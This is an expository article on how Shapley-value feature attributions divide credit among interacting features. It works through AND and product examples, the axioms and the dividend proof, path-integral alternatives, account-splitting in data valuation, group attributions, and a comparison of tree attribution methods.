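# How Shapley values divide credit between interacting features: AND, OR, XOR and other worked cases

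## What a Shapley attribution computes when features interact

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to that output. For example, an attribution for a model that scores loan applications might split one applicant's score into amounts for income, age and other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the many attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and describe the Shapley value as the most extensively studied.

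The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can earn something together and must then divide it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953, online edition 2009). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he applied it to a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work it and peasants who have labour but no land. Neither side can harvest anything without the other, so there is no natural way to divide the crop between them. In feature attribution, the features replace the players and the model's output replaces the crop.

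*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) illustrates the same difficulty with a function of two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The term x₁ belongs to feature 1 and the term x₂ to feature 2, but the product x₁x₂ belongs to neither alone. Because the ordinary Shapley value gives only one number for each feature, it divides the product between the two, and its axioms determine the division. Some extensions, such as the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, report a separate number for the pair.

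### From a model to a table of coalitions

A Shapley attribution explains a model's output on one particular input, called the explained input. A coalition is a set of features that count as present, meaning they keep their values from the explained input. The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), usually the model's output when only the features in S are present.

A model cannot run with features missing, so the absent ones need substitute values. One option is to take these from a baseline, which is a fixed reference input. Then v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their values from the input being explained and all others have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The alternative is to average the output over values that the absent features take in data. The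 choice between the two methods can change each feature's share of the credit.

Suppose the explained input of the small model is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Two features make four coalitions:

| Features present | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| feature 2 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| both | (2, 3) | 11 |

The Shapley value uses only the numbers in the last column. Two models that produce the same four numbers get the same attributions, even if their formulas are entirely different or one of them is a neural network.

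### The formula

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on which features are already there. In the table, feature 1 adds 2 when it joins the empty coalition and 8 when it joins feature 2. The Shapley value is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all orders in which the features can join. For d features,

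φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order with all orders equally likely, exactly the members of S come before i. To see why, count the orders that qualify: the members of S can come first in |S|! ways, then i, then the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, out of d! orders in all. Shapley summed up the value in the same terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

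With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single features, and 1/3 for joining both. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey note that exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software then estimates the average, for example by sampling orders in which the features join.

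With two features only two orders exist, and each has weight 1/2:

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(2)].

Write s₁ = v(1) − v(none) for the solo effect of feature 1, its marginal contribution when it joins first. Define the pairwise interaction as

I = v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

Rearranging this definition gives v(both) − v(2) = s₁ + I. Feature 1 therefore contributes s₁ when it comes first and s₁ + I when it comes second, and the average is

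φ₁ = s₁ + I/2.

The same steps give φ₂ = s₂ + I/2. Each feature's Shapley value is its solo effect plus half of the interaction, whatever the interaction's size or sign.

In the table, the solo effects are 2 and 3, and the interaction is I = 11 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 6. Each feature's share is its solo effect plus half the interaction, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 for feature 1 and 3 + 3 = 6 for feature 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the same shares. If feature 1 joins first, it contributes 2 and feature 2 contributes 9; if feature 2 joins first, feature 1 contributes 8 and feature 2 contributes 3. With the baseline (1, 1), the same model and input produce the values 3, 5, 7 and 11, so the interaction is 2 and the shares are 3 and 5. These shares add up to 8, the difference between the output 11 and the baseline output 3.

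### Four axioms

A cruder rule, which gives each player the average worth of the coalitions that include that player, helps show what the axioms are for. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, set up a game with three players. Alone they are worth 1, 2 and 4; players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 7, and all three are worth 8. The cruder rule gives them 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25 instead of 8. It also lets a change in one player's contribution alter another player's credit. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition. If player 2 raised the worth of each of its coalitions by 3, player 1 would still add exactly 1, but player 1's figure would rise from 4.25 to 5.75.

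Four axioms rule such things out. In terms of features they are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features with the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither get equal attributions.
- Null feature: a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero gets an attribution of zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's attribution under v is the sum of its attributions under the two.

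Shapley originally listed three axioms, because one of them covered both efficiency and the null-feature condition, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. Game theorists normally assume that the empty coalition has a value of zero. A model's output at the baseline is seldom zero, so in attribution we first subtract v(no features) from every coalition's value, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged.

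The Shapley formula satisfies all four properties. In any one order, each feature's contribution starts from the value of v where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features), and their averages across orders have the same sum. If two features are symmetric, swapping them turns every order into another equally likely order with their contributions exchanged, so their averages are equal. A null feature contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. Additivity holds because the formula only adds and subtracts values of v and multiplies them by constants.

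### Dividends, and why the axioms split them equally

The harder half of the argument is showing that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. This is done by splitting the value function into pieces simple enough for the axioms to determine how credit is divided in each one.

The dividend of a coalition T, written D(T), is the part of v(T) that no smaller coalition within T accounts for. Dehez (2024), in *Axiomatization of the core of positive games*, credits the concept to a 1959 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. The calculation works upwards from small coalitions. The dividend of the empty coalition is v(none), and the dividend of a single feature is its solo effect. For a pair, one takes v(both) and subtracts the dividends of the two features and of the empty coalition, which leaves exactly the pairwise interaction I. In general D(T) equals v(T) minus the dividends of all smaller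 coalitions within T, and writing this out gives an alternating sum:

D(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R), over all coalitions R within T, including T and the empty one.

In the three-player game of Gevaert and Saeys, players 1, 2 and 3 have individual dividends of 1, 2 and 4. Players 2 and 3 together have a dividend of 7 − 2 − 4 = 1, which is the only joint effect in the game. The other two pairs have dividends of zero, and so does the trio, since 8 − (1 + 2 + 4 + 1) = 0.

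The argument also uses the unanimity game of T, a value function that equals 1 for every coalition containing all of T and 0 for every other. A multiple of a unanimity game is a pure joint effect, because its value stays at 0 until the last member of T joins the coalition, then changes to the full multiple. The argument below assumes that v(none) has been subtracted from every coalition's value.

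1. Any value function is a sum of pure joint effects, one for each non-empty coalition T, of size D(T). For a coalition S, the pure joint effects that count are those whose members all lie within S, and the definition of dividends guarantees that they add up to v(S). No other sizes would work, because once the smaller coalitions have theirs, only one value for D(T) gives the right total for T.
2. In the pure joint effect of T, a feature outside T never changes anything. The null-feature axiom gives it zero.
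3. Take two features inside T and any coalition that contains neither. If one of the two joins, the other is still missing, so the value stays at zero. Both features thus have the same marginal contribution, zero, to every such coalition, and symmetry gives them equal shares. That goes for every pair of members, so all members of T have equal shares.
4. By efficiency those shares add up to D(T). Each of the |T| members gets D(T)/|T|.
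5. Additivity puts the pieces back together. The attribution of feature i is the sum of D(T)/|T| over all coalitions T that contain i.

Each step leaves only one possibility, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The Shapley formula satisfies them, so it must agree with the equal-shares expression. In the three-player game, the equal-shares expression gives 1, 2 + ½ and 4 + ½, which add up to 8, and averaging over the six orders gives the same numbers. For two features, the expression reduces to the solo effect plus I/2. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of D(T), so the members of T share a negative dividend equally too. Dehez traces both the decomposition into unanimity games and the equal-shares expression to Shapley's 1953 paper.

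The theorem requires the axioms to hold for every value function, but someone explaining a model has only one. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the subgames of v, which restrict v to some of the features, and for the value functions that result from adding and subtracting those subgames. The pure joint effects of v are sums and differences of this kind, so the five steps use only value functions in that collection.

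### How much rests on each axiom

All four axioms are necessary. Without the null-feature axiom, a rule could divide the total equally among all features, including unused ones. Without additivity, it could divide the total equally among the features that are not null, giving 5.5 each in the two-feature table. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight, does not satisfy efficiency. It still splits a pair's dividend in half, but it gives each member of a trio only a quarter of the trio's dividend and leaves the last quarter unassigned.

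Symmetry is the axiom that matters most for interactions. Without it, a rule could assign the whole interaction of 6 in the table to feature 1, for shares of 8 and 3, or to feature 2, for shares of 2 and 9. Under either rule, the shares still sum to the correct total, null features get zero and additivity holds. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the family of rules that divide each dividend among the features in its coalition using fixed non-negative weights. The Shapley value is the rule in this family with equal weights.

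The equal split is therefore a convention for dividing a joint effect, and no measurement of the model could confirm it. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the axioms give the Shapley value little justification as an explanation of models, and that efficiency is the property to insist on because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. That seems to undervalue symmetry. An unequal split needs a reason to favour one feature, and when the effect is purely joint, the four values of v provide none. Knowledge from outside v can provide a reason, however. Someone who knows that one feature causes the other may want to count only the orders in which the cause joins first, which makes the case for an equal split much weaker.

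The axioms also concern v, though people tend to read them as guarantees about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = X₁ + X₂ with explained input (2, 2), where the two features are independent and average 1 + p and 1 + q in the data. If v averages over the data, the shares are 1 − p and 1 − q. These differ whenever p and q differ, even though the formula treats the features alike and their explained values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) disputes this because v itself is not symmetric when p and q differ. Its value is 2 plus the average of X₂ with only feature 1 present, and 2 plus the average of X₁ with only feature 2 present. The mathematics supports the reply, but a reader who expects the symmetry axiom to apply to the model will still be misled.

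The null-feature axiom has the same gap. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. The explained input has x = 5 and y = 5, a rare combination, and in the data x equals 5 only when y does. If v(S) is the average output over the data points that match the explained input on S, then knowing that x = 5 is enough to know that y = 5, and x receives half of the total, about 11.25 out of 22.5. With a fixed baseline, x receives no credit, because changing an unused feature cannot change the output.

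### Sign preservation

A feature whose marginal contributions are never negative cannot get a negative Shapley attribution, and the same holds with "positive" in place of "negative". This follows because the Shapley value is an average of the feature's marginal contributions with positive weights. "Sign preservation" is a descriptive name for this property, not one of the standard axioms.

If a feature's contributions are never negative and at least one is positive, its attribution is positive, because every contribution has a positive weight.

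Sign preservation is closely related to the monotonicity axiom in Gevaert and Saeys, under which no player gets a negative value if v never falls when a coalition grows. That axiom places a condition on all players at once, whereas sign preservation places one only on the feature in question. Sign preservation also follows from the strong monotonicity of Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, by comparing v with a value function that is zero everywhere.

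The guarantee can hold even when a dividend is negative. Dehez gives a three-player game in which each player alone is worth 0, players 1 and 2 together are worth 1, players 1 and 3 are worth 1, players 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. The trio's dividend is 3 − (1 + 1 + 2) = −1, and each player's share of it is −1/3. But no player lowers the worth of a coalition by joining it, and the Shapley values are all positive: 2/3, 7/6 and 7/6.

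The guarantee does not apply when a feature's marginal contributions have mixed signs. In the same model, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and x₁ = 2, feature 1 contributes 2 when it joins first and 2(1 + x₂) when it joins second, so its share is the average, 2 + x₂. At x₂ = 3 both contributions are positive and the share is 5, as before. When x₂ is below −1, the second contribution is negative. The share is 0.5 at x₂ = −1.5, 0 at x₂ = −2 and −1 at x₂ = −3, although in all three cases feature 1 raises the output when it joins first and lowers it when it joins second.

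## AND and products: two features that count only together

The model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ combines solo effects with a joint effect. Dropping the first two terms leaves f = x₁·x₂, in which neither feature has any effect alone when the baseline is (0, 0). If the features can only be 0 or 1, the product is a logical AND, like an alarm that sounds only when the system is on and a door is open. For the explained input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

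| Features present | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

For AND, both solo effects are 0 and I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so each feature gets 0 + 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives the same result, because the feature that joins second contributes the full 1. An OR of the two features also gives each 1/2, because the feature that joins first contributes the full 1. In a product of d features, each gets 1/d of the output, because each is equally likely to join last.

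### Large and small factors

For the explained input (10, 0.1), the model's output is again 1, and it is 0 if either feature is set to its baseline. The four values of v are the same as before, so each feature again gets a share of 1/2, even though one is a hundred times as large as the other.

The equal split doesn't clearly conflict with the idea that credit should follow influence, because which feature has more influence depends on how it is measured. Feature 1 has the larger value, but the output is more sensitive to feature 2. Adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to x₁ raises it by only 0.1. Proportionally, the two features have equal influence, since a 10% increase in either raises the output by 10%. They are also equal if influence means the effect of returning a feature to its baseline value, which is the only kind of change that v records.

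*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for value functions that average over data. Suppose the model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages, so v(S) is zero if any feature is absent and f(x) if all are present. Each feature therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. With two features at (−2, 3), the output is −6 and both features get −3, although one is below its average and the other above.

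In a linear model with independent features, by contrast, feature i gets its coefficient times the difference between xᵢ and its average, so the attribution reflects an unusual value or a large coefficient. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values for products are of little use for finding which change in the data would move the prediction most. They compare these values to a rule that gives the same amount to every feature with a non-zero effect in a linear model.

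The criticism is fair for that purpose, but the result depends heavily on the zero averages. If two independent features have averages m₁ and m₂, working through the four coalitions gives

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ + m₂) and φ₂ = ½ (x₂ − m₂)(x₁ + m₁).

When both features average zero, each formula reduces to half the product. When both average 1, the input (10, 0.1) gives shares of 4.95 and −4.95, which sum to zero because the output is 1 both at the averages and at the explained input. The two features therefore get equal shares if the modeller centres them before multiplying, but generally not if the modeller multiplies the raw values.

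### When one feature enters as a square

In the function x₁·x₂², doubling x₁ doubles the output and doubling x₂ quadruples it, so feature 2 has more influence even in proportional terms. But with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1), v is again 0 for the empty coalition and for each feature alone, and 1 for both features together, so each feature still gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

The Aumann–Shapley method, which machine-learning researchers use under the name Integrated Gradients, divides the output differently. It moves all features from the baseline to the explained input together, along a straight line, and credits each feature with the change that its own movement produces along the way. For a baseline b, the share of feature i is

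(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dt, with the derivative taken at the point b + t(x − b).

In this example the line consists of the points (t, t). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂² = t², and the one with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 for feature 1 and 2/3 for feature 2. The same steps for x₁ᵃ·x₂ᵇ, with positive exponents, give a/(a + b) and b/(a + b), so credit is proportional to the exponents. The split still doesn't depend on the sizes of the values. For the plain product at (10, 0.1), feature 1 gets 10 · ∫ 0.1t dt = 1/2.

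In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) link the two methods. They divide each feature's move from the baseline to the explained input into m equal steps, treat each step as a player, and add up the steps' Shapley values for each feature. With m = 1, this gives the ordinary equal split.

For x₁·x₂² the result has a simple formula. A step of feature 1 adds (1/m)(p/m)² if feature 2 has already taken p of its steps, and in a random order p is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Averaging over p and adding up the m steps gives feature 1 a share of

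1/3 + 1/(6m).

That is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two and about 0.337 for fifty. Belahcen and Mussard ran the calculation on x₁x₂² + x₃, where the x₃ term does not affect the split between x₁ and x₂, and report 0.333 and 0.667 at fifty steps. They call the division into 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and the equal split a permanent bias.

"Ground truth" seems too strong. Their theorem guarantees that for smooth functions the steps converge to the path integral, so the experiment confirms that the two calculations agree but can't show that the path integral is the right way to divide credit.

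The Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the four corners, where each feature is at either its baseline or its explained value. The path integral also depends on the outputs in between, and it is calculated on the assumption that the features move in a straight line. If x₂ lags behind, so that the features follow the path (t, t²), the path integral's shares become 1/5 and 4/5.

The path integral also depends on the scale of measurement. For example, a box with height x₁ and a square base of side x₂ has volume x₁x₂². The path integral gives 1/3 of the credit to the height and 2/3 to the side. If we record the area of the base, z, instead of its side, the volume is x₁z and the path integral gives 1/2 each to the height and the area. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline gives 1/2 each in both cases. Someone who prefers the path integral therefore needs a reason to think that the intermediate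 values and their scale are meaningful.

Belahcen and Mussard took 138 applicants with low scores in the German Credit data set and found, for each, a changed application that the model would approve. They then used both methods to divide the gain in score among the changed features. The two methods ranked the features differently for 17 applicants, or 12.3%.

One applicant's score rose by 0.657. The equal split credited the checking account with 0.333 and the credit history with 0.177. With five steps per feature, the checking account got 0.439 and the credit history 0.093. Much of the difference came from how the two methods divided the joint effect of these features. The equal split gave each feature 0.066, while the calculation with steps gave the checking account 0.114 and the credit history 0.018.

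For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard blend the model's outputs at the two end values. Blending both features in a pair this way makes their joint effect proportional to t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the fractions of the way each feature has moved between its end values. Any number of steps divides such an effect equally between the two features. The uneven split must therefore come from the model's outputs at in-between values of at least one of them. For features like these, it is hard to say what an in-between value would mean for an applicant.

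The methods can disagree about signs. In a heart disease model built from decision trees, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a measurement from an exercise test had a joint effect of 0.0103. The equal split gives each of them about 0.0034. The stepwise calculation gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077, and Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive share for cholesterol as a sign error that could mislead doctors. The negative share means that the joint effect tended to fall as cholesterol moved towards its explained value. This describes the model's behaviour between two patients' records, which is weak evidence about what cholesterol does in a patient. It also covers only this joint effect, not the rest of cholesterol's attribution.

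The step-based ranking and the equal split showed little practical difference in a test on handwritten digits. Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of their attribution. The classifier gave 7 a probability of at least one half after four pixels with the step-based ranking and after five with the equal split. Both took six pixels to reach 90%.

### Splitting one partner into several

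Suppose the base of the box need not be square, and its two sides are separate features. The volume is now x₁·x₂·x₃, and with a baseline of zeros each feature gets 1/3 of the credit, even if the model multiplies the sides of the base first. The base as a whole therefore gets 2/3, compared with 1/2 when its area was a single feature.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study this effect where money depends on it. Their players are people who supply training data and receive payments according to the Shapley value. Two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart receive 1/2 each. If one of them divides the same data among k accounts, and the data are worth nothing unless every part is present, there are k + 1 players with equal shares. The provider who split now receives

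k/(k + 1)

in total: 2/3 with two accounts, 3/4 with three and 10/11 with ten. The honest partner's payment falls to 1/(k + 1), although the partner supplies exactly what it did before.

Burnat and Davidson turn the example into an impossibility theorem. No payment rule can both match the Shapley value for every possible set of accounts and prevent providers from gaining by splitting. Matching the Shapley value fixes every payment, and with two accounts those payments let a provider gain by splitting. The theorem holds even if the value function takes only the values 0 and 1 and never falls when data are added.

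The Banzhaf value, which does not satisfy efficiency, removes the incentive to split in this example. Each of the k + 1 players gets 1/2ᵏ, so the provider who splits into k accounts receives k/2ᵏ in total, which is 1/2 with one or two accounts and 3/8 with three.

Real data sets usually have some value without each other, so the gains from splitting one among several accounts should be smaller than in a pure joint effect. Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight providers and a simple classifier. Dividing one provider's data among three accounts raised that provider's total payment by a factor of 1.60. In a pure joint effect with eight providers, the factor would have been 2.4.

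Their remedy is to group accounts that seem to belong together and treat each group as one player. When the provider had also copied examples across the accounts, the ordinary Shapley payment rose by a factor of 1.74, and grouping by similarity reduced the factor to 0.96. When the accounts had no examples in common, similarity could not be used to tell which accounts belonged together, and the factor stayed at 1.61.

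If a joint effect needs all the pieces of a feature, splitting that feature raises its total share at the expense of its partners. This can happen without any intent to manipulate the result, such as when a text model breaks a word into several tokens or an analyst stores a category as several columns of zeros and ones.

Copying a feature can have the opposite effect. Kumar and colleagues consider a feature C that always equals another feature B, with a value function that averages over the data points matching the features present. Suppose we apply their formulas to the product of A and B, which are independent and each average zero, and the product is 1 for the explained input. Without the copy, A and B get 1/2 each. With it, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so A adds the full 1 whenever it joins after either of them. Feature A then gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The total for B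 and its copy falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though the model's predictions on the data are the same. With a fixed baseline, adding a copy that the model doesn't use would not change any feature's credit.

If the analyst knows which pieces belong together, there are two established ways to undo a split. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe both:

- The set-based Shapley value treats each group as a single player. For the box, the height gets 1/2 and the base gets 1/2.
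- The Owen value first divides the output among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. The height gets 1/2 and each side of the base gets 1/4. This amounts to averaging only over orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another.

Both depend on the analyst's choice of groups. Naudot and colleagues warn that a different grouping creates a different game, so scores from two groupings are not directly comparable. They also point out that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually.

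### Letting the model determine the groups

An analyst could also try to find the groups by testing which features interact. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, motivate this with the function x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and average zero. Feature 1 has a solo effect of 1. Features 2 and 3 have no solo effects but a joint effect of 2, which they share equally, so all three features get a Shapley value of 1.

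Sivill and Flach object that changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the impact of changing x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers it by 2. These three losses add up to 5, but the output is only 3, so an attribution that satisfies efficiency cannot credit every feature with its full loss. Shapley Sets avoids this problem by giving 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair {x₂, x₃} as a whole.

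To find the groups, the method tests whether the contribution of one set of features changes when another set is present. It first tests one feature against all the others. If they interact by more than a chosen threshold, it halves the second set and tests each half, repeating this until it finds the individual features that interact with the first. It adds these to the group and looks for more features that interact with it. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n features, far more slowly than the number of coalitions. Since the finished groups don't interact with one another, each group's Shapley value as a single player is its effect when it joins alone.

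Sivill and Flach tested the method on three formulas with seven features. It found every group, which is the useful result. It also had an error of zero, while the errors of ordinary Shapley values averaged between 0.34 and 1.14, but the test counts the full value of a group as the correct answer for each of its members. For 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the correct answer would be 2 for both features, so any rule that divides the output between them counts as wrong.

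On a model of Boston house prices, Sivill and Flach removed the feature or group with the highest score and measured how far the prediction remained from the reference prediction. The average distance was 0.020 with Shapley Sets, when absent features took average values, and about 0.046 with two standard ways of estimating Shapley values. Removing a group can mean removing several features at once, which they acknowledge may affect the comparison.

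The groups can also become too large to be informative. In x₁·x₂·x₃ all features interact, so the method returns a single number for all of them, a limitation that Sivill and Flach point out. A chain of pairs also forms a single group. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, features 1 and 3 interact only with feature 2, but all three are grouped together. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Shapley Sets gives the group a value of 2, while the individual Shapley values are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which at least show that feature 2 takes part in both products.

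In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) ask instead whether a proposed group is a sensible unit for a particular model. They express the model's output as a sum of AND effects, which need every feature in a set to be present, and OR effects, which need at least one. The Shapley value splits each effect equally among its features, as it does with dividends. They define a group's attribution using only the effects that involve all of its members. For example, a group of two features gets two fifths of an effect that involves both of them and three others.

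This attribution can differ from the sum of the members' Shapley values. Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference consists of the shares members receive from effects that involve some but not all of the group. In x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the pair {x₂, x₃} gets 2, the same as its members' sum, because no effect involves only one of them. The pair {x₁, x₂} gets 0 because no effect involves both, although its members' Shapley values add to 2.

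The new attribution measures how much a group's members contribute as a unit, so it leaves out any effects they have alone. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values were 5 and 6. If all the effects count as AND effects, the group of both features gets only the joint effect of 6, even though it contains every feature in the model and the output is 11.

It also doesn't remove the dependence on how features are counted. In x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the pair {x₂, x₃} gets 2/3, the sum of its members' values. This involves no conflict under the theorem, but treating the pair as a single player would give it 1/2.

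Zheng and colleagues tested whether such groups act as units in trained networks. They trained networks to reproduce 20 sums of products, so the correct groups were known. They then scored groups from 0 to 1 by the proportion of the effects credited to a group's members that came from effects involving the whole group. The score averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted as a unit, 0.590 for those that sometimes did and 0.013 for those that never did.

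They then fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored about 0.74 in both models. The pair "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425 in BERT-large. These individual examples don't show how reliably the score separates good groups from bad ones in text. In image classifiers, regions that formed a recognisable part, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random sets of regions.

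Zheng and colleagues studied KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Professional players picked ten stones in a position, and the researchers computed attributions for groups of these stones. Some of the groups with strong joint effects matched shapes that players recognise. Others did not fit human intuition, and the expert players said they had learned something from them.

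## Fever and cough: what happens when a model relies more on one partner

The two features of an AND get equal shares because nothing in the value function distinguishes them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) breaks the tie by giving one feature a small extra effect. It compares two decision trees, each of which applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests and outputs a disease risk score.

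- Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise.
- Model B is the same, except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough.

The explained input is a patient with both symptoms. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the data, and v averages over the absent features:

| Features present | v in model A | v in model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
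| fever | 40 | 45 |
| cough | 40 | 50 |
| both | 80 | 90 |

In model A, each feature adds 20 when it joins first and 40 when it joins second, so each gets 30. In model B, fever still adds 20 or 40 and gets 30, but cough adds 25 or 45 and gets 35.

Cough's share rises by only 5 because half the patients in the data have a cough, so the extra term already adds 5 to the average output. If 90% had a cough, independently of fever, the share would rise by 1. With a fixed baseline of no symptoms, cough's share would rise by the full 10, from 40 to 50, and fever would get 40 in both models.

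The documentation for SHAP, a software package for Shapley attributions, shows the same pattern on a different scale. An AND that outputs 1 gives each feature 0.375, and adding 1 whenever the first feature is present raises that feature's share to 0.875. Multiplying the AND by 80 and the extra effect by 10 gives the 30 and 35 above.

### How cough loses credit in a path-based method

An older method, proposed by Ando Saabas, follows the input being explained down the tree. At each test, it credits the change in average output to the feature tested.

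Model A tests fever first. The average rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B tests cough first. The average rises from 25 to 50 after the cough test and to 90 after the fever test, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

| | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
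| Path-based method | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Cough loses 15 points of path-based credit from model A to model B, although B relies on it more. Each path-based number is a marginal contribution, but from only one joining order. The feature tested last joins second and gets the larger contribution, and cough is tested last in A but first in B.

The order changes because tree-training algorithms commonly start with the test that most reduces the squared error. In model B, testing cough first reduces the mean squared error by 625, compared with 400 for fever. In model A, both reduce it by 400, so either could come first. A stronger effect can therefore move a feature towards the top of the tree, where the path-based method gives it less of the joint effect.

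Model A could also test cough first without changing its output for any patient. The path-based method would then give fever 40 and cough 20, so its attributions depend on how the tree is arranged as well as on the function the tree computes.

The bias grows with the number of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that in an AND of many features, tests near the top get much less credit than tests near the bottom. Suppose the AND has five independent features, each present in half of the data. The average output doubles at every step, from 1/32 to 1, so the first feature gets 1/32 and the last gets 1/2. Each feature's Shapley value is 31/160, or about 0.19.

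Lundberg and colleagues find the same fault in two common measures of a feature's importance across a whole data set. The first, gain, is the total reduction in squared error from the tree's tests of a feature. For cough, it falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B. The second is the number of times the tree tests a feature, which for cough falls from two to one.

They also asked 34 people, recruited online regardless of machine learning expertise, to divide the 60-point rise in model A between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most popular answer. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path-based method does. This supports equal shares for an AND, but it is weak evidence about how credit should change between models, because the task involved only model A.

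### Strong monotonicity

The property that the path-based method lacks is strong monotonicity, which Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, used to characterise the Shapley value. Take two value functions v and w with the same features. If

w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every coalition S without i, then feature i must get at least as much under w as under v. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this consistency. The Shapley value satisfies it because it averages marginal contributions with weights that are the same for every value function. From model A to model B, cough's contributions rise from 20 and 40 to 25 and 45, so its share cannot fall.

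Fever's contributions are the same in both models, so by applying the condition in both directions, we find that its share must also stay the same. Pintér (2008) calls this requirement marginality in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*. The path-based method violates it too, since fever's share rises from 20 to 40.

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Additivity and the null-feature axiom are not needed. The two trees happen to contain the whole argument for two features:

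1. In model A the features are symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them half of 60.
2. Fever makes the same contributions in model B, so it must get 30 there as well.
3. Efficiency leaves 65 − 30 = 35 for cough.

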